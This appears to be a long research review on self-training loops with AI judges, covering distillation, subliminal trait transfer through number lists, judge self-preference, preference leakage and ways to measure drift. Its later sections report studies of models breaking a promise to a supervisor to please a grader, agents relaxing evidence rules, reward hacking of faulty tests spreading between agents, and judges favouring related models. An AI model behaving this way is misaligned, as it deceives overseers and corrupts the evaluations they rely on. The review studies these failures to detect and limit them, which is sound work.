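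The repeated-training experiments with *Quark* showed a similar trade-off. Keeping low-scored text preserved variety but reduced toxicity less. Falahati and colleagues also kept the wording more varied by dividing the choices between two judges.

Changing the prompt is easier than retraining but has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. The researchers did not measure the answers' quality. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

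## What does repeated distillation pass on?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or scores of another, the teacher. In most of the loops so far, the student trained only on finished text. It can also train on the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible tokens, which carry much more information.

Suppose a teacher model, partway through a sentence, gives the word "river" a probability of 70% and a rarer word 0.1%. Each text sampled from the teacher has only one word at that point, usually "river", so a student trained on such text may never see the rarer one. If the student instead trains on the full list of probabilities, it gets the 0.1% from a single example. Training on the full list removes one source of model collapse, but the list also includes faint preferences of the teacher that a reader of the text would never notice.

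In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. The teacher works much like a judge that scores every token instead of every answer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how misaligned behaviour spreads, compares all three methods.

Developers distil judges as well as models that write text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual steps. A large model scores a varied set of answers and explains its scores, a smaller model trains on these judgements, and the developer checks the small judge against human ratings. The classifier that imitates Llama 3's ratings of web pages came from a similar process. The small judge also learns the large one's biases, such as a preference for long answers. Its faults appear later, in the text of the models it trains, rather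 than in its own text as a distilled writer's would.

### Why self-distillation first helps and then harms

In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same design, and each new model trains on the previous model's predictions. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, worked out what happens when a model fits a curve to data and pays a penalty for complexity. They split the training labels into independent patterns. Each fit multiplies the strength of a pattern by

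d / (c + d)

where c is the weight of the penalty and d is large for patterns that the penalty barely affects, such as a smooth trend, and small for patterns that it discourages, such as rapid wiggles. The next fit multiplies what remains, so the weakest patterns disappear first.

In the example below, c is 0.1 and the labels contain three patterns, each of strength 1. Two are real, the trend and the finer detail, and the third is noise. A perfect model would therefore have strengths of 1, 1 and 0. The last column is the sum of the squared differences from those values.

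| Fit | Trend (d = 10) | Detail (d = 1) | Noise (d = 0.1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The first three fits remove noise faster than they remove detail. After that, little noise is left, and each fit mainly removes detail. The model can still produce a smooth trend, but nothing finer.

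A heavier penalty in a single fit can't reproduce this effect. One fit can make the trend at most 100 times as strong as the noise (10 divided by 0.1), however large c is, while ten fits in the example make it over 900 times as strong.

In the full theory, c changes between fits because each fit is allowed a fixed amount of error. As the labels shrink, predicting zero everywhere eventually keeps the error within that limit, and the model collapses. In Mobahi's example, with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, this happened after four fits.

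The researchers then distilled image classifiers for more than ten rounds on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, without a judge model. Accuracy on new pictures rose at first and then fell. Earlier studies had stopped after one or two rounds and reported only the improvement.

The theory covers curve fitting and, approximately, very wide neural networks, so it doesn't predict how a language model will behave. *SPECTRUM* (2026) reports a comparable result for a model trained for five rounds on its own unselected programs. The model solved more problems at the first attempt, but the variety of correct solutions among 64 samples fell to 66.4% of its starting level. The paper's modified method kept 89.9% of the starting variety.

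Variety can also fall when the teacher scores the student's work. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studied a model that acts as its own teacher, scoring its attempts after seeing one correct solution. Seeing that solution makes the teacher assign higher probability to attempts that resemble it, so they score higher than equally correct attempts that use a different approach. The trained models matched or beat reinforcement learning on average but did badly on unfamiliar problems that needed a range of strategies.

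### A preference hidden in numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The experiment has four steps:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
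3. A student, built on the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the same method also passes on misaligned and unsafe behaviour.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per teacher. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with its standard system prompt (a background instruction) and 97.9% with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. But the effect depended heavily on the set-up. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and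 its rank sets the number of added parameters. The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. It also largely disappeared, falling from 50.4% to 12.9%, when they trained the student with the standard system prompt but tested it without one.

Other results are also mixed. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found transfer in models that also read images, and the effect was stronger with more training data. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student sometimes acquired a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait could miss the change.

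### Why the starting model matters

Cloud's theorem explains why a shared starting point helps. Let v be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on some unrelated inputs respond to small parameter changes. On those inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about Jv. If a student begins at the same starting point and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

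η JᵀJv

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this movement by v:

vᵀ(η JᵀJv) = η‖Jv‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from another model, its outputs respond differently to parameter changes, so the two Js no longer match and the result could have either sign.

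*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a single training step from the shared starting point, while real training takes many. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction, because the instruction doesn't change the teacher's parameters.

The experiments still largely fit the theorem. Cloud's attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which training on ordinary prose passed a trait between different model designs, which training on numbers had failed to do.

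*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also tested repeated distillation, in which each student becomes the next teacher. Of the seven traits tested, those that reached the first student then decayed slowly or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. A slowly decaying trait can still last for many generations. If each student kept 90% of its teacher's preference, about 35% would remain after ten generations.

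### Can labels or scores carry a trait by themselves?

In these experiments the teacher generates the training data. A judge usually generates none of the text that the student trains on, so it influences the student only through its scores.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B write five number lists for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model. It scored a list by how much more probable the list became when the judge's instructions said that it loved a certain animal:

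score = log p(list | loves cats) − log p(list | neutral)

The best and worst lists formed a preference pair. The researchers trained one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, then compared how strongly the two preferred the animal in multiple-choice questions. In a second round, each student wrote new lists for the unchanged judge. The figures are the gap between the two students, apparently in percentage points.

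| Animal | Supervised, round 1 | Supervised, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The supervised students trained only on the list marked as preferred in their version of the labels. Their gap grew in the second round, but the much larger DPO gap shrank. The claim in the study's summary that traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore holds only for the supervised students.

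The scoring rule also made transfer easier than it would be with an ordinary judge, because subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything except the animal preference. When the judge instead chose between two lists in writing, the effect was weak and often went in the wrong direction.

A similar rule can select from existing data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs by how an instruction to be flattering or misaligned changed a small model's probabilities. Training on these pairs passed the trait on, even to students built on other models. But the pairs contain real conversations, so what the answers say may carry some of the signal.

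In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a more ordinary setup in which the judge's whole score was the reward. The students, small Llama and Qwen models, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the list. Because a student also changes for reasons unrelated to the animal, they paired every run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal.

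Of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two failed a check on list format and 17 showed clear transfer after 80 updates. In those 17, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between paired runs by a factor of only about 1.02 to 1.18. The students' actual answers hardly changed.

The signal was mundane. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and an instruction about a given animal shifted a judge's scores in favour of larger or smaller numbers. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family or had 8 billion parameters. Those judges also had hidden preferences, but they favoured different lists, which didn't push the student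 the same way.

Kim and Choi repeated the test with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. At the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed transfer, four in the judge's direction and two against it. After 80 updates, the choices implied by the students' probabilities had shifted by at most one percentage point. This change is minor, but the training data contained no rude words that a reader could have removed.

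### Chains of learners

Psychologists study a similar process in people, called iterated learning, in which each person learns from examples the previous person produced. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the classic result that a chain of ideal learners ends up reproducing their prior, which is what they expected before they saw any examples. If they expect 60% of explanations to open with a definition, the chain tends towards 60%, whatever the first examples looked like.

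That result applies to learners who sample from their beliefs. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the chain becomes more extreme if each learner adopts only its most probable hypothesis. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of 60% can then end at 100%. A check between generations can steer the chain by removing hypotheses that fail it.

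In one experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models had to work out from examples which objects turned on a light. Each generation's examples went into the next generation's prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the generations, the models increasingly settled on rules in which the screen left the light off. By the sixth generation, their beliefs covered far fewer possible rules than at the start.

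Without a check, the final rules from an older GPT-3.5 explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. They explained 7.0 when the model checked its own rules and 7.7 when an outside program did.

In another chain, models invented acronyms. When half the starting examples spelled common words, the share of common words rose to 96%. Passing on only the unusual acronyms held the share at 50%. Ren and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with repeated DPO, counting each update as a generation, while a separate judge model ranked its answers for helpfulness. The answers grew longer over the generations, but more slowly when the researchers told the judge to prefer concise ones.

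In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran longer chains of ten generations with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each generation started from the original base model and trained on 50,000 passages from its predecessor, so only the text carried changes forward. The share of English test verbs with regular forms rose from 62% to 87%, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by generation 3. The rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter, and patterns such as rhetorical questions disappeared earlier than basic sentence structures.

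The correlation between sentences' similarity in meaning and their similarity in structure improved at first, from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31. When the researchers kept only the 70% of passages that Llama 2 13B scored highest, the correlation was still 0.48 at generation 10. It was 0.33 when they kept a random 70%, so the benefit came from the scores rather than from having less data. Filtering by score also slowed the growth of regular verbs, to 71%.

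Repeated rewriting can narrow a model's output even faster, without any training. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models asked to paraphrase their own paraphrases soon alternate between a few versions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar cycles when the model always picks the most probable next token, but found that other chains can keep producing new sentences.

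None of the training experiments on preference labels, judge scores and iterated learning used a student as the judge for the next generation. This gap is important because Kim and Choi's judges passed on hidden preferences only when they shared a base model with the student. A developer who builds each judge from the model just trained creates that match. Such a judge might also have absorbed some of its predecessor's preference, and its scores could then pass the preference on again.

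## Can a judge and the models it trains come to favour each other?

Collusion-like drift is a growing mutual bias between a judge and the models it trains. If it occurred, the judge would increasingly inflate its scores for related models, which are those that learned from its scores or text, or that share its base model.

At least four things could produce the extra credit:

| Explanation | How it raises the score | How to check for it |
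|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | The judge prefers wording that it finds easy to predict | Compare answers that the judge finds equally probable |
| Shared errors | The judge makes the same mistakes as the model, so it misses them | Give the judge the correct answers |
| Learned tastes | The model has learned to write what the judge already liked | See whether the original judge gives the same extra credit |
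| A learned signal | Judge and model have both come to use a feature unrelated to quality | See whether only later judges reward the feature |

Only a learned signal resembles collusion. Suppose the best answers in a loop happen to open with "Good question". A judge built from these models could learn to treat the phrase as a mark of quality, and the next model would then use it more often. The phrase wouldn't help readers, and a judge from outside the loop would ignore it. A signal could also be much harder to notice, like the preferences that distillation can pass on through lists of numbers.

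### A test for favour

Suppose the judge in a loop and an independent judge both score answers out of five.

| Answers from | Judge in the loop | Independent judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related models | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated models | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

The judge's favour towards related models is

(4.5 − 3.9) − (3.8 − 3.7) = 0.5 points

The second difference removes the judge's general leniency, which here adds 0.1 to every model's score. Real differences in quality also cancel out. If the related models improved and scored 0.2 higher with both judges, the first difference would still be 0.6.

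This works only if better answers raise both judges' scores equally. In the example, the judge in the loop puts related models 0.7 points ahead of unrelated ones, and the independent judge puts them 0.2 ahead. If the related models really are better and the independent judge uses a narrower range of scores, part of that disagreement isn't favour. Let g be the true lead in quality, and let a and b be the points that the loop's judge and the independent judge add for each unit of quality. The test then gives

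favour + (a − b) · g

With a lead of 0.4, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the real favour would be 0.3, and the other 0.2 would come from the difference in scales. The same problem arises if the independent judge can't follow difficult reasoning that the related models do well. If the independent judge shares some of the favour, perhaps because it has the same base model, the test underestimates the favour.

A result of 0.5 isn't enough to tell which of the four explanations is right. It also isn't enough to show drift, which would mean that the favour rises over the generations, for example from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5.

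### Do judges prefer their own answers?

The first research on this favouritism studied judges that graded their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that three language models could pick out their own text more than half the time. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own text changed in proportion. This suggested that a judge might prefer a text because it recognised it as its own.

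Later work found a simpler cause for much of the measured self-preference. A model that can't answer a question may also judge answers to it badly, and so vote for its own wrong answer by mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how often judges voted for their own answer when a competitor's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, so that the judge had no answer of its own to prefer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

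The remainder varied widely. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of the vote, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 62.0% and 19.3 points. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 paper's news-summary experiment, GPT-4 was about 18 points less likely to vote for its own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker summaries. That result comes from 59 examples in one news collection, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker.

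In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 ideas for a story from the same list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own choices a higher average score than other models' choices. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between sets, the average difference was 0.003 points.

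The judges did respond to labels. A set described as "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than the same set described as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen it. The researchers wrote these labels, so they aren't a signal that a model learned, but the result shows that judges can reward a mark of authorship that is unrelated to quality.

Self-preference did persist in a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The effect remained after adjustments for the order of the answers and the judges' generosity. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names would not solve the problem. Unlike the choices of story ideas, the medical answers contained each model's own wording, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

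### Familiar text and shared mistakes

A judge may also favour other models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) to compare answers from the same four families, with no judge grading its own text. For each family's answers, they took the support from that family's judge and subtracted the average support from the other three. Each judge had to choose between two answers and couldn't be lenient to both, so they didn't need a second subtraction to correct for leniency.

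The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of its support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, this figure ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and Yi's was also 7.6. Measuring how much each judge prefers its own family to other families would have been misleading. That method gave Qwen 16 points and Yi about zero, mainly because Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's were weaker.

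The favour shrank when Awuni and colleagues accounted for how familiar the text was to the judge, but not when they accounted for human verdicts on the answers. On average, judges assigned tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' text. Adding this measure of familiarity to the statistical model reduced the effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. Familiarity is therefore a strong candidate for the cause of much of the favour, though the analysis doesn't prove it.

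For shared errors, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. The basic formula is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. If the real figure is 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The study's version also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

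Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. They passed more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Similar models may also write alike, so familiar wording could explain some of the effect.

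Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Replacing a judge with another developer's leading model may therefore provide less independence than it seems to. In an experiment with 12 pairs of models, stronger models gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike.

### Can training create the favour?

In the studies so far, judges and writers were related before the experiment began. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created this relationship through training. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

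The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same contest between their students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives that student 45%. GPT-4o's figure is 14% above their average of 52.5%. Gemini then gives its own student 55%, while GPT-4o gives it 40%, so Gemini's figure is 16% above their average of 47.5%. The leakage score is the mean of 14% and 16%, which is 15%. A real difference between the students affects both judges' verdicts, so it largely cancels out.

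For GPT-4o and Gemini, the measured score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. These last two judges may not have favoured their students, or they may have had similar preferences and favoured both judges' students equally. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Further tests with Mistral students, GPT-4o and Gemini showed how the score depends on the relationship and the training method:

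| What the student learned from | Who judged it | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by the judge itself | The same model | 23.6% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge | A model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Answers by a more distant relative | A model from another series in the family | 2.8% |
| The judge's preferences between pairs of answers, using DPO | The same model | 5.2% |

The DPO result is most relevant to loops where the judge supplies only scores. It suggests that one round of preference labels creates some favouritism, but much less than training on the judge's own writing does.

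The judges didn't seem to recognise their students' answers, identifying them at around or below chance when asked. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the text did carry clear traces of its source. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Familiar text or learned tastes explain these results better than deliberate favouritism does.

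### Models that follow the grader

A model can learn tastes without having any concept of a judge. It may write long answers simply because long answers earned high rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their behaviour based on what they have learned about a grader's preferences.

The researchers took four saved stages of a reinforcement-learning run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about what different people and systems wanted. For one test, some documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while others reversed the two. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise.

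| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to want completion | Broke it when the grader was said to want honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap widened from 16 to 78 points, so the later version sided much more with the grader. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to follow the grader rose across the four stages, though the rise was clear on some sets and smaller or uncertain on others. Little changed when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other.

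Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model favoured the grader described in the documents, an automated system for scoring code. They did not test whether a judge gave the model extra credit. The result still matters for a closed loop, because a model that acts on information about its judge might adapt to a new judge without many rounds of selection.

### How acceptance spreads among agents

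Mutual approval can also develop while models work together, with no change to their weights. *PROVE* (2026) studied agents that accepted or rejected work and were supposed to reject it if a log was missing. When they did, they received feedback that the rejection was wrong. The agents often wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule, accepted the next piece of work without evidence and received a reward, which encouraged them to do it again. On average, they gave in after two such corrections. Of the rejections that drew this feedback, 58% led to an unsupported acceptance, compared with 4% after the researchers trained the agents to rely on verified evidence.

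*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads. Agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests and allowed agents to report a problem instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

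The label on a cheat affected how often other agents copied it. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But agents could still learn the method from a rejected cheat. When an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated, so this spread didn't depend on a judge that favoured the cheats. Models also differed in how they responded. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

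This spread happened in context, without retraining. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if they entered a training set. A loop that selects accepted work for training could include such cheats.

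### Has anyone shown that favour grows?

None of these experiments applied the test to a series of judges built from successive models.

The best evidence of growth comes from a loop in which one model writes questions and another answers them. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two such pairs for three rounds, using Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The question-writer read a document and produced a question with a proposed answer. The solver trained on these questions and proposed answers, and its later attempts determined the question-writer's reward. The reward was highest when only one of the solver's five attempts matched the proposed answer, and zero when none or all did.

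The reward didn't depend on whether the proposed answer was correct. A wrong answer could therefore enter the solver's training, reappear when the solver answered another question about the same document, and help the question-writer earn a reward. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, checked the answers against the documents but did not influence training. From round 1 to round 3, the share of comparisons in which the question-writer and solver gave the same wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for the smaller models and from 0.3% to 8.8% for the larger ones.

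Using a separate solver to set the rewards didn't help if it had trained on proposed answers from the same documents, where the shares were 6.4% and 8.7%. When the solver had trained only on other documents, they fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. The cause was therefore partly the history of the training data, which a judge can share with a model even if their weights differ.

This experiment shows shared errors growing during training, but it doesn't fully demonstrate collusion-like drift. The solver's agreement set the reward, and no judge scored answer quality. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure whether the solver agreed more with its own question-writer than with an unrelated one. The experiment covered three rounds and one family of models.

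An older result shows that a model can increasingly overrate its own output without being retrained. In Xu, Zhu and colleagues' *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models scored and revised their own translations ten times. On a scale spanning 25 points, GPT-4 initially scored its translations from Yoruba 8.1 points higher than a human rater did, and by the end the gap was 14.6 points. The human scores showed no measurable improvement. But the procedure kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which would select translations that the model overrated even if its standards never changed.

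Zhou's self-rewarding experiment allows a rough version of the test, comparing answers from before and after training instead of answers from unrelated and related models. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 8 percentage points more for the original Qwen3 judge than for the Gemma judge, and by 15 more than for the Llama judge, which suggests that the related judge favoured the trained model somewhat more. However, the Gemma judge accepted more wrong answers to begin with, so its acceptance rate had less room to rise. The Gemma and Qwen3 judges both came to accept about two-thirds of the wrong answers they would previously have rejected. Most of the effect may therefore come from answers that mislead many judges. Zhou also found less inflation when Llama 3.1 8B judged itself, because it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

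Other evidence suggests that favour need not grow quickly. Li and colleagues used one Mistral student's answers to train another, with the same judges. The judges still favoured the second student, but no more than they favoured students trained directly on their own answers. The leakage score was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts, compared with 23.6% for the directly trained students.

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model for software tasks compared pairs of its own successful attempts as it trained. Every ten training steps, the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts against those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement stayed around 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, though it declined somewhat late in training. The model's performance continued to improve. The decline could be an early sign of drift, but the model judged only its own attempts, so these comparisons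 can't show whether it favoured its own work over other models'.

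## How can drift be measured and limited?

A developer can measure drift by keeping the first judge, a fixed set of early outputs, and a sample of human-labelled outputs outside the loop. In each generation, the new model answers the same prompts as the first model did. The first judge and the new judge each score both the early answers and the new ones.

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
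| Old judge | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| New judge | 3.8 | 4.1 |

A developer who scored each generation's outputs only with that generation's judge would see a rise of 0.9, from 3.2 to 4.1. The change of judge accounts for 0.6 of this, because the new judge gives the new outputs 4.1 and the old judge gives them 3.5. The other 0.3 comes from the change in the outputs, as scored by the old judge.

The new judge's score for the old outputs helps explain the 0.6. It gave them 3.8, which means it is 0.6 more lenient to both sets. If it had given them only 3.3, it would have raised their score by 0.1 and the new outputs' score by 0.6. That difference could mean that the new judge favours the new model or that it is better at recognising real improvements. The test for favour, which uses an independent judge and unrelated models, can help distinguish these explanations.

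The 0.3 isn't necessarily an improvement either. The model may have learned to write what the old judge overrates, as Wang's models did with their frozen judges. An old judge can also be too harsh on new work. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025. Only people or a program that checks answers can show whether the new outputs are better.

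### How many human labels does this take?

Suppose the judge agreed with people on 80% of answer pairs in the first generation, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 75%. With a separate sample in each generation, the number of labels per sample is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)²

or 1,090. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. At two minutes per label, each generation needs about 36 hours of work.

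Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take only about 290 labels per generation, but detecting a fall to 79% would take more than 25,000. A developer who compares each generation only with the one before can therefore easily miss a slow decline. A judge that loses one point per generation will be down to 75% after five, and detecting that drop by comparing it with the first generation would take only 1,090 labels per generation.

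Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. After a first alarm, a developer could label a second sample before deciding whether to abandon the run.

Testing both judges on the same labelled pairs takes fewer labels than testing them on separate sets. Suppose the new judge is wrong and the old judge right on 8% of all pairs, and the reverse is true on 3%. Detecting this five-point fall in accuracy takes about 340 labels, which the developer can reuse in every generation. However, reused labels cover only old outputs, and the judge's new mistakes may occur only on new ones, so some of the labels have to be fresh.

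### What each anchor can stop

| Anchor | What it limits | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | Loss of variety | Errors in the scores | Finding text that no model wrote |
| Human labels | Leniency and overrated features | Faults that people overlook | Time and expertise |
| Programs that check answers | Rewards for wrong answers | Anything the program doesn't test | Writing the tests, where tests are possible |
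| Frozen judge | Growing leniency | Features that it overrates | Running an extra model |
| Unrelated judges | Favour and errors within one family | Errors that most models share | Running several extra models |

Real data and accurate scores solve different problems. In the three-answer example, mixing in the original data preserved variety but kept bringing back poor answers. Unrelated judges help only if they make different mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Tan and colleagues pooled the answers of two copies of one model, which are even less independent. Old outputs can also anchor training, for instance as the rejected answers in preference pairs.

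Real data is becoming harder to identify, because text from the web now includes models' writing. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, screen a collection before training by comparing it with text from before generative models were widespread. They measure the range of vocabulary, how sharply the frequency of rare phrases drops off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. The collection's score is its distance from the older text:

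s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where f holds the three measurements, μ their averages in the older text, and Σ describes how they vary together there. Dividing by Σ stops two related measurements from counting twice.

In small tests on English text, the score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained. Myakala and colleagues could not show that removing synthetic text helps, because a model they trained on contaminated data was no less accurate. They also warn against removing more text than the synthetic share, since that would discard real data.

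### Keeping score labels comparable

With score conditioning, changing the judge also changes what the labels in the training text mean. One solution is to include the judge's version in the label, such as "judge 2, score 4". The model can then learn each judge's standards separately, and a user can ask for text that the stricter judge would score 4. But each version then has fewer examples, and the newest judge has the fewest at first.

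A developer can keep labels consistent by having the latest judge re-score the whole collection at each generation. If each generation adds a million documents, ten generations require 55 million scores instead of 10 million. The labels will all be inflated if the latest judge is lenient. Keeping the first judge avoids both the extra scoring and the later judge's leniency, though every label will contain the first judge's errors.

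Ranks stay informative, but the meaning of a text's rank within its own generation changes as the texts change. Ranking each text against the fixed set of old outputs reduces this problem. For example, if a page scores higher than 70% of the fixed set and a new judge adds 0.6 to every score, the page will still rank above 70% of the set, provided the scores haven't reached the top of the scale. Once most new texts outrank the whole set, the developer needs a harder set with a new version number.

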